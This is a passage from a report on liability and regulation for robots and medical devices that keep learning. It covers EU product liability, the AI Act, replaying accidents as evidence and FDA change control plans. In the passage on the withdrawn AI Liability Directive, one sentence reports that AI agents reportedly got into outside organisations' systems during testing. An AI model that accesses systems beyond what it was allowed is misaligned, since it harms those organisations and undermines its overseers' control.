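If the retraining was not substantial, the integrator is not a manufacturer, and the technician has to prove that the integrator was negligent. The Directive's fallback test exempts changes that the maker foresaw, so a maker that carefully records the danger of unauthorised retraining might, oddly, relieve the integrator of strict liability.

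It is also unclear whether the warehouse is liable if it retrains the robot for its own use, since it doesn't supply it to anyone else. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who produces a product for their own use, which suggests that the warehouse could be liable. But "putting into service" means the first use of a product that has not previously been on the market, so the warehouse's use qualifies only if the retrained robot counts as a new product.

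Article 25 of the AI Act applies a similar idea to regulatory duties. A deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, and the system stays high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it gives another AI system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must generally give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. Since the amendment of July 2026, this article probably no longer applies directly to a warehouse robot, though the Machinery Regulation has its own rule on modifiers. Becoming the provider does not in itself make a company liable to the technician, but it does determine who had to make sure the retrained robot was safe. The Product Liability Directive's preamble cites that same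 responsibility as the reason for making modifiers liable.

### Cases in which nobody has to pay

Some injured people will still receive nothing under these rules. The robot may have been as safe as anyone could expect, as in the ladder case. The ten-year limit may have passed, or every liable company may be bankrupt. Several proposals address such cases.

Compensation funds are the simplest option. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate people who cannot find a liable and solvent company, preferably without using public money. The Article covers only damage from defective products, so the worker who fell off the ladder might not qualify. Outside the Directive, states can also compensate people harmed by products that are not defective, as some already do for medicines. If 10,000 robots cause two uncompensated injuries a year, each costing €60,000, an annual levy of €12 per robot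 would cover them. But careful and careless makers would pay the same flat levy, so it would give them no reason to build safer robots.

Strict liability for operators would make whoever runs the robot pay for the harm it causes, even without proof of a defect or carelessness. In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended this for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports that a study the Parliament published in July 2025 also called for a dedicated strict liability regime.

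It is hard to decide who the operator is. The warehouse chooses where and when the robot works, while the maker chooses how it learns. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 proposed treating both as operators and holding liable the one with more control over the risk. For a robot that learns from a fleet, that would usually be the maker. The technician would then sue the same company as before, but would no longer have to prove a defect.

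Aviation offers a precedent for holding the user responsible instead. Guerra and colleagues explain that in the United States, airlines pay for accidents caused by autopilots, and autopilot makers rarely do. One reason is that regulators examine autopilots so closely that few foreseeable risks remain. Another is that pilots have a duty to watch the autopilot and take over if it becomes unsafe. Neither reason applies well to the example robot, which has no pilot and which nobody inspected after it began to learn.

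Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available, as it does for cars, but the law would still have to specify whose insurer pays. Premiums would also be hard to set, because insurers base them on the past accidents of similar machines, and robots that learn on the device become less alike over time. An insurer might respond by requiring a fixed minimum distance and regular records, which would be useful in themselves.

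One proposal would make the robot itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Guerra and colleagues quote a description of how this might work. An official register would list the robot, its owners would have to give it a minimum amount of capital and perhaps insurance, and injured people would direct every claim to it. They would not have to work out which company taught the robot what.

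But companies would have to provide the capital and premiums anyway, so a fund or an insurance policy could do the same job without making the robot a legal person. Guerra and colleagues also note that the threat of liability does not deter a robot, which has no wealth or freedom to lose. A maker could also give each robot a small sum and treat that as the limit of the maker's own liability. The 2019 expert group rejected legal personhood for robots, finding that existing persons and organisations could answer for the harm. That still seems right for a robot whose maker wrote the learning rule and whose owner is a company that can be traced.

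### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The technician's negligence claim against the warehouse depends on the country. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to reduce these differences. It would have left operators liable only for fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission abandoned it in February 2025, and national law still governs such claims (Baker McKenzie, 2026). ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* quotes the Commission's reason, that there was "no foreseeable agreement", and its promise to assess whether to propose something else.

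Some members of the European Parliament objected at once. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal there, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, later asked the Commission to revive it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Others considered going to court, but the Legal Affairs Committee rejected legal action on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

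The dispute revived in autumn 2026, mainly because of software agents rather than robots. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during testing. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens demanded new rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". She wants an act that also covers testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

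The Commission defended the withdrawal. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments' reluctance and said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive provide partial cover. Benifei answered, in an interview that Soares cites, that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

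Benifei is right that the AI Act gives injured people no general right to damages. But the Product Liability Directive fills much of that gap for robots, since it already treats their makers much as van Sparrentak would treat the maker of a phone charger. A revived AI Liability Directive would matter most to someone who can sue only the warehouse, for instance because the robot was not defective or is more than ten years old.

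## How can an injured person prove that learning caused the harm?

Benifei's complaint that victims struggle to prove causation also applies to claims against the maker. Under Article 10(1) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the technician must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Medical records prove the broken wrist, but the defect and the causal link are harder to prove because the best evidence is inside the robot.

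The technician has to show that the defect, rather than learning itself, caused the injury. But the alleged defect here is either the learned behaviour or the lack of any limit on learning, so the technician's case involves learning either way. The maker can offer other explanations for the injury. For example, pallets may have narrowed the aisle that afternoon so that the robot would have passed at 0.4 metres even on its first day, in which case learning made no difference.

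### Evidence that keeps changing

A robot that learns on the device keeps changing after an accident, unlike a snapped brake cable, which stays as it was until someone inspects it. If the warehouse put the example robot back to work and the gap it leaves when passing people kept shrinking by 4 millimetres a day, the gap would be 28 centimetres a month later. An expert who examined the robot then would be testing a different version from the one that hit the technician. If its memory holds only recent trips, the record of the accident may be gone too.

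This is less of a problem with fleet learning or retraining by the maker, because the maker will normally have a copy of every version it released.

### Replaying the accident

The most direct test of causation is to feed the robot's own recording of the accident to an older version of its software and see whether that version would have acted differently. For the example robot, an expert could do this in four steps:

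1. Stop the robot from learning, and copy everything that affects its behaviour: the learned parameters, the stored memory, the rest of the software, the settings, and the sensor recordings from around the time of the accident.
2. Get the version as sold from the maker's archive, and the version from the moment of the accident from the robot or its latest backup.
3. Run the recording through the accident version. Its commands should match those the robot gave on the day. If they don't, the recording is incomplete or the version is the wrong one, and the test can go no further.
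4. Run the same recording through the version as sold, change nothing else, and compare the commands.

Suppose the crate stuck out by 45 centimetres. In variant A, where the route planner learns, the planner as it was in month five steers the robot 40 centimetres from the technician, and the crate hits him or her. The planner as sold steers the robot 100 centimetres away, and the crate misses by 55 centimetres. The crate was just as badly loaded in both runs, so the learned change explains why only one ended in a collision.

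If the maker kept monthly backups, the expert can also work out when the robot became dangerous. If the drift was even, the versions from the end of the first four months would have passed at 0.88, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.52 metres. All four would have missed, the last by 7 centimetres. The timing could matter if the maker stopped supplying updates in month two and argues that the defect arose after the robot left its control.

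In variant B, where the stopping function learns, the expert compares stop commands instead. The version as sold issues a stop command when the technician is about a metre away, and the month-five version does not. The expert then has to calculate whether the robot could have braked in time.

If the technician argues that the defect was the missing limit, the expert should compare the month-five version with a copy that has a minimum distance of 1 metre and is otherwise unchanged. The version as sold would be a worse comparison because it also lacks five months of harmless learning.

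*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) identifies four features of some AI systems that make causation hard to prove: they learn statistical patterns rather than causes, their workings are opaque, their behaviour is unpredictable, and they may go on learning. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission, argue that these difficulties remain even if the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs. Replay avoids the problem of opacity, because the expert only compares what two versions of the robot do and does not need to interpret the neural network. But it does not explain why the robot changed. To find out whether the reward or an impatient packer was responsible, an expert would have to repeat the training without the suspected influence, which is expensive and may not give a clear answer.

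### Where replay falls short

Often the version that was running at the time of the accident no longer exists. Suppose the latest backup was made two weeks earlier. With that version, the robot would have passed the technician at 45.6 centimetres, and the crate would have missed by 6 millimetres. The expert can try to recreate the missing version by repeating the learning from stored data, but small differences in the order of the data or in the random numbers used can produce a different model.

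Some models also choose their actions partly at random, so the same recording can lead to different commands. The expert then has to run each version many times. If the crate hits in a fraction *p* of runs with the accident version and a fraction *q* with the version as sold, the share of collisions due to learning is

(*p* − *q*) / *p*

provided that learning did not also prevent some collisions. With 900 hits in 1,000 runs against 9 in 1,000, the share is 99%. With 30 against 20 it is only a third, and the technician would lose in any court that requires learning to be the more likely cause.

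The hardest problem is that the recording shows only what the sensors picked up on the path the robot actually took. Once the older version steers elsewhere, its cameras would see something else, and the technician might move differently too. From that point the expert needs a simulation, with assumptions about how people behave. This is less of a problem in variant B, because the scene is the real one until the older version orders a stop. In variant A, the older planner may begin to swing wide several metres earlier.

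Taken to an extreme, the argument would invalidate any replay. A robot that had made only wide passes all day would have reached the lift later, by which time the technician might have left. A court would probably disregard this difference in timing, much as it would not blame a car crash on the driver having left home on time. It seems reasonable to start the replay when the robot first detected the technician.

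The technician may not need a replay. Trip records showing that the passing distance fell from 1 metre to 0.4 metres over five months are good evidence of a defect, and in the United States a jury might infer negligence from them. A replay becomes important when the maker accepts that the robot's behaviour drifted but denies that this contributed to the injury.

### Getting the evidence from the maker

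The maker has most of the files, and Article 9 of the Directive requires it to disclose the relevant evidence it has once the technician has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A medical report, a photograph of the crate and a statement from a worker who remembers the robot keeping further away would probably meet that test. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists design documents, source code, training and validation data, and test reports as evidence the maker may have to disclose. Learned parameters should qualify too, since replay is impossible without them.

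Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets by restricting access or allowing only redacted copies. A redacted neural network would be useless for replay, so it makes more sense to give an independent expert access under a duty of confidentiality.

Under recital 42 of the European Union's Directive, the maker may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, such as a table of passing distances by week. Running a replay goes beyond compiling, so the technician may have to pay for one, and the expert may need the maker's software and hardware to run the files.

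Article 9 applies only after a claim has reached court, and it covers only evidence that the opposing party has. The Directive leaves pre-trial procedures and evidence held by third parties to national law, and it does not stop the warehouse from resetting the robot the next morning. If the technician sues the warehouse for negligence instead, Articles 9 and 10 do not apply, because they cover only claims about defective products.

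### What a court can presume

Article 10 lets the technician rely on presumptions in five situations. The maker can try to rebut each of them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | How the maker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective | Show that it did not have the evidence, or prove that the robot was safe |
| The robot breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective | Show that the robot complied, that the rule concerns another risk, or that the robot was safe anyway |
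| An obvious malfunction causes the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The robot was defective | Show that the robot worked properly, or that the use was unforeseeable |
| The technician establishes a defect, and the injury is typical of it | The defect caused the injury | Show, for instance by replay, that the injury would have happened without the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both | Show that proof is not so difficult, that the claim is unlikely, or that the presumed fact is wrong |

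A maker that refuses to hand over the month-five parameters will struggle to rebut the presumption of a defect, because it would need them to show that the robot was safe. But a maker that never saved any parameters has nothing to disclose, so it probably escapes this presumption. Whether a maker faces a penalty for deleting saved parameters after the accident depends on national law.

Recital 46 partly closes that gap by extending the presumption for breaches of safety rules to products that lack the legally required means to log information about their operation. The maker could still rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as warehouse video of the robot keeping its distance, since a missing log does not by itself make a robot dangerous. The maker could also argue that the recital covers only missing *means* of logging, not logs that were kept and later deleted. In addition, the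 article requires a rule intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered, and a logging rule is not obviously intended to prevent wrist injuries. The recital favours the technician here, but it cannot override the article.

The lawmakers' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Variant B is closer to this example than variant A, because a robot that fails to stop for someone in plain view has clearly malfunctioned, whereas the planner in variant A worked as designed.

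The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult should help most when replay fails. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works. The technician has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the robot's software works. They must still show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The Directive does not define "likely", but the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. A replay on a two-week-old backup and records of steadily shrinking distances might be enough.

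Good records can help either side. If the maker can produce every version, the technician will struggle to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but will have the material to prove the case in the ordinary way. The maker can also use replay to show that the robot would have hit the technician even when new, but this defence is risky because it suggests that the robot was defective from the start.

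### Who has to keep records, and for how long

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events needed for monitoring after sale. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

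After the July 2026 amendment, neither article applies directly to the example robot. The European Union is to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation already contains recording rules of its own, in Annex III:

- A log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
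- Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year after collection.
- Every machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. The Annex sets no retention period for this evidence.

In variant A, the rules on safety software and safety decisions probably do not cover the route planner, because it does not perform a safety function. In variant B, the one-year rule applies to the stopping function's decisions. The five-year rule may not cover the version that the robot produced for itself in the warehouse, because nobody "uploaded" it.

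One year is also shorter than the time the technician has to sue. Suppose the maker sold the variant B robot on 1 March 2027 and it broke the technician's wrist on 1 August that year. The maker could delete the accident data in August 2028, but the three-year limit for suing would not expire before August 2030. The technician should therefore ask for the data early, even while still recovering.

Article 9 of the Directive, on disclosure, covers any relevant evidence that the maker has, with no exception for safety logs. A maker might argue that a court cannot order disclosure of the five-year log and the one-year data in a damages claim, because the Regulation requires them "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The better reading is that "exclusively" limits why the Regulation makes machines record the data.

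None of these logging rules mentions learned parameters. A version log may contain only a name and a date. A record of safety decisions may show that the robot detected the technician and carried on, but not what the version as sold would have done. A maker could keep all of these logs and still be unable to supply the month-five model for a replay. Saving the model as well would take little storage. Daily copies of a 100-megabyte planner over five years take up about 180 gigabytes per robot. A change-control plan can specify how often to save the model.

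## How do medical device regulators approve changes before they are made?

Makers of hospital monitors often need a regulator's approval to change their software, a step that makers of warehouse robots can usually skip. Medical regulators therefore had to decide early what to do about products that keep learning. Several now review a change-control plan before the product is sold. The best documented is the American predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

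A medical device that needs authorisation in the United States usually reaches the market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

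Authorisation covers the device as the FDA reviewed it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must submit it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. For a device with premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review time, so a company that retrained its model every month would have about three newer versions ready by the time it got a decision on one, and might well stop improving the model rather than keep resubmitting it.

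### From discussion paper to statute

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed to review future changes at the same time as the device itself. The maker would list the changes it planned and describe how it would make and test them. If the agency accepted the list and the method, the maker could make those changes later without a new submission.

The FDA published an action plan in January 2021. On 29 December 2022 Congress wrote advance review of changes into law by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would otherwise need a new submission is exempt if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may also require particular labelling, set performance requirements, and require notification when the device does not work as intended under the plan.

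Section 515C applies to many kinds of device, but the guidance described here is about AI. The FDA issued a draft in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers the new title the most noteworthy change, because it refers to AI-enabled software in general rather than only machine learning.

The current version dates from 18 August 2025, and its changes seem more political than technical. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists the same three parts of a plan in the August version that the FDA set out in December. The guidance is only a set of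 recommendations, but a maker that wants the benefit of an authorised plan has to follow that plan.

### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. It might accept "retrain on new recordings from the same sensors to reduce false alarms, with no more than a stated loss of sensitivity", but "improve the model over time" would be too vague. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device.

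The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker explains where new data will come from, who will label them and how it will guard against tampering. It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If the maker plans to use the same test data several times, it should explain how it will stop developers from gradually learning what is in them.
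- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data, or a date in the calendar.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass mark in advance. It compares the new version with both the latest version and the original one, so that a series of small losses cannot add up unnoticed. If the software drives hardware, the maker has to test the effect on the hardware too.
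- **Update procedure.** The maker describes how the new version will reach users, what it will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also suggests explaining how the maker will check that critical safety features such as alarms still work, and when it would return devices to an earlier version.

The protocol must also require the maker to record the failure and withhold the change if a new version misses the pass mark. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Without that rule, a maker could keep testing until a poor version passed by luck.

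In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests keep the risks under control. The manufacturer also considers the combined effect of the changes. For example, it might plan to let a monitor accept signals from a cheaper sensor and to retrain the monitor's model to ignore more noise. Either change could be safe alone, but a model that had learned to ignore more noise might miss a real emergency in the cheaper sensor's poorer signal.

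### Changes that do not belong in a plan

By statute, a device changed under a plan must keep its intended use. The FDA thinks a plan should generally also keep the indications for use, which are the conditions and patients for which the maker offers the device. The agency doubts that it could judge most changes to the indications in advance, but it may allow small ones, such as naming an additional component that works with the device.

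A plan best suits changes whose results the maker can measure against something it already knows. These include better accuracy from retraining on the same kind of data, compatibility with another model of the same scanner, and better performance for a group of patients the device already serves. Whether a change is acceptable also depends on the risk, so the FDA may allow a change to software that sorts images but reject the same kind of change to a ventilator.

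The FDA also expects most amendments to the plan itself to need a new submission, because a maker that could relax the criteria its changes must meet would in effect be authorising those changes itself.

### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers updates that software installs by itself, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. Nobody checks what the software has learned before these updates take effect. The FDA has not ruled out plans for such updates, but it says they are more complex, suggests that makers set firm limits on how far an automatic update can go, and recommends discussing the plans with the agency before applying.

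A plan must also state whether every device will receive the same change or whether devices will differ between hospitals or even between patients. For local changes, the maker has to explain which local conditions justify them. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker plans to adapt the model to individual sites and retrain it for patients with a condition for which the maker previously had too little data. If the new version passes the agreed tests against patient outcomes and adverse events, the maker can install it at the relevant sites without a new submission.

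In a second version of that example, the maker has to use a different reference standard, which is the basis for deciding what the right answer was. The change still matches the plan, but the method doesn't, so the maker needs a new submission. This requirement makes sense because the choice of reference standard can determine whether a model passes.

### A monitor with fewer false alarms

Another of the FDA's invented examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, much like reducing unnecessary stops in variant B of the example robot. The danger is also the same, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to sound fewer alarms overall, which could mean missing patients who are unstable.

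The plan therefore requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but if the original detected 95% of emergencies and the margin were 2 percentage points, the new version would have to detect at least 93%.

The maker retrains the model, and false alarms fall from ten per patient per day to six. In a test on 1,000 recorded emergencies, the new version detects 945, or 94.5%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of recordings, is about 93.1%. The new version passes because this is above 93%. The maker updates the labelling, informs the hospitals, records the change in its own files and installs the update.

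If the maker had tested only 400 emergencies and detected 378 of them, the score would still have been 94.5%, but the lower end of the interval would have been about 92.3% and the update would have failed. A plan therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

The margin is the most important number in this plan because it sets how much extra danger the FDA will accept. With a margin of 2 points, the update might miss up to 20 more emergencies in every 1,000. That may be worthwhile if nurses have begun to ignore a monitor that gives ten false alarms a day. The FDA makes this decision before anyone has trained the new model.

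In the FDA's second version of the example, the maker retrains the model, and its sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged. Unexpectedly, though, the model can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker would like to advertise this ability but needs a new submission first, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. The ability might save lives, but nurses might also rely on predictions that nobody has tested properly.

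### What users learn, and what happens if the maker departs from the plan

The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan, that it uses machine learning, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, makers should add a summary of how well the device now performs, what data they used and how they made the change. The labelling should describe only the version that users have, including any changes specific to their site. The public summary of the device should outline the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, although makers can leave out trade secrets.

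The maker keeps the evidence for each planned change itself instead of filing a new submission. American rules require makers to keep such records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. That is generally much longer than the one year for which the EU's Machinery Regulation requires data on a robot's safety decisions to be kept.

If the maker makes a significant change that the plan does not cover, or makes a planned change by the wrong method, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, which makes it illegal to ship between states. The FDA can have the devices seized or ask a court for an injunction. The maker does not have to make every planned change, and it can send in a new submission instead of using the plan.

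When a competitor seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan, the statute also requires it to use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker has since updated under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### How many devices have a plan

Most makers do not use the scheme. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. American companies made 17 of the 28.

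Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis also found that most manufacturers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025. They called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

One likely reason is that plans are voluntary, as an FDA official told a conference covered in RAPS's *Experts*. A plan also takes work before the device is sold and brings benefits only later, and a company in its first year may not know which changes it will want. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so a company in a hurry to start selling has an obvious reason to withdraw it.

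Some makers have updated their devices under these plans. Fibresolve software helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. This procedure is careful, but the model stays locked between periodic retrainings, unlike a device that changes itself while in use.

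Marketed medical devices that use machine learning are generally locked once authorised, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release. It reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026. Any continuously learning device that has been through the approval process would be a rare exception. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

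Few of these plans are for robots. The 2024 count leaves only six plans for all specialties outside radiology, neurology and anaesthesiology, so surgery and rehabilitation had at most six between them. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements to surgical systems that learn from use. The FDA has made guidance on AI and surgical robots one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

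### Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the maker manages changes through its quality system and a notified body oversees them. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must approve a change that could affect safety or performance before the maker carries it out. The notified body can discuss planned changes with the maker, but the Regulation has no direct equivalent of the right that section 515C gives makers.

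The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which European national authorities agree on how to apply the rules, published guidance on "significant changes" called MDCG 2020-3. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it concerns only older devices still on sale under certificates from before the Regulation. Those devices lose their transitional status if their design or purpose changes significantly. The guidance helps a maker decide whether it can keep an old certificate, and was not meant as a test for new AI devices.

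The AI Act comes closer to the American scheme, because a high-risk system needs no new conformity assessment for a planned change that the provider documented at the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and that its concept of substantial modification does not match anything in device law. A planned retraining might therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation. In June 2025 the MDCG and the EU's AI Board published questions and answers on how the two laws fit together (MDCG 2025-6), but guidance cannot combine the two legal tests.

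*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) attributes the difference partly to who writes the rules. The United States leaves AI in medicine to the FDA, whereas the EU's AI Act covers many sectors. A specialised agency can ask for a device's sensitivity in a specific group of patients, but a general statute needs wording that also applies to other products, such as recruitment software.

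Canada's approach resembles that of the United States. Makers of devices in Canada's two highest risk classes need an amended licence before they make a significant change. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets them include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the licence application. In 2023, Health Canada, the FDA and the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles for these plans. Under the principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and suited to the product's whole life.

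The MHRA helped to write those principles, but British device law is still based on regulations from 2002, which were not written for software that keeps learning. The agency has been preparing reforms for software and AI for several years. In October 2026, American and British officials were discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

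Japan legislated for advance approval of changes before the United States did. A 2019 amendment to its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act created a scheme called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), which began in 2020. The maker has its plan of changes confirmed in advance, then notifies the authorities when it makes one, without applying for approval again. In the United States the maker only has to document the change. Notifying the regulator takes the maker a little more paperwork, but it lets the regulator know which version is in use.

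These schemes may converge. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules, finalised a document in August 2026 on how agencies can adopt PCCPs and what a plan should contain, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the document does not address PCCPs for anything other than software. This is a drawback for robots, because a software change can also require changes to the brakes or sensors.

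### Can anyone outside see whether the plans work?

Critics complain that the public learns too little about AI devices, and the same problem affects the plans for changing them. A hospital choosing between two monitors would want to know how much sensitivity each is allowed to lose in its next update. The FDA recommends publishing the performance requirements but does not force makers to disclose commercial secrets.

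Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* point out that the FDA receives reports from manufacturers and has other non-public sources, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that the agency is inattentive. But they also see a real problem in clinicians being unable to read those sources. Publishing the pass mark and the result of each update would reveal little that a competitor could copy, so the case for keeping them secret is weak.

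Monitoring after release is a more serious weakness. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a device's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. If a monitor's sensitivity falls from 95% to 92%, it misses 30 more emergencies in every 1,000, but each hospital sees only a few of them. A doctor who reviews one may reasonably treat it as expected, since no monitor catches every emergency.

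The FDA expects makers, who hold the data, to track their devices' safety and performance as they make changes, and it can require them to give notice when a device stops working as intended. However, a maker can argue that it does not need a special plan for monitoring performance in use, and the FDA relies on inspections to check that makers follow their procedures. A 2025 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, cited by the FDA Group, found that the FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections and over a fifth of the staff at its device centre.

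Another criticism is about fairness between patients. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) distinguishes variation over time from variation between places. Most of the debate has been about whether a regulator should authorise only the version it saw or also later ones. But with local updates, two patients with the same illness at different hospitals may also get different advice from the same product on the same day. Doctors can learn this from site-specific labelling, but patients probably won't. The difference is easier to defend if both hospitals get better results than they would from one common version, which the maker could test before release.

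It is also hard to tell whether an update has improved a device, because the patients change along with the software. Suppose a model scores 90% on last year's test data, and its successor scores 93% on this year's. If the old model also scores 93% on this year's data, this year's patients were easier to diagnose and the update did not improve the model. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA scientists (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) propose separate measures of how much an update improves the model on current data, how much of the change in score comes from the data, and how much of its earlier knowledge the model keeps. In simulations, models learned steadily and forgot little when the patient population changed gradually. When it changed quickly, they had to trade off learning from new cases against retaining earlier knowledge.

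## What does the EU AI Act require of a system that changes itself?

The European Union's AI Act makes an exception for changes planned in advance, as the American scheme for medical devices does. The exception matters only for high-risk AI systems, and since July 2026 the rules for those systems have covered far fewer robots than lawmakers intended.

### Which robots the full rules cover

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

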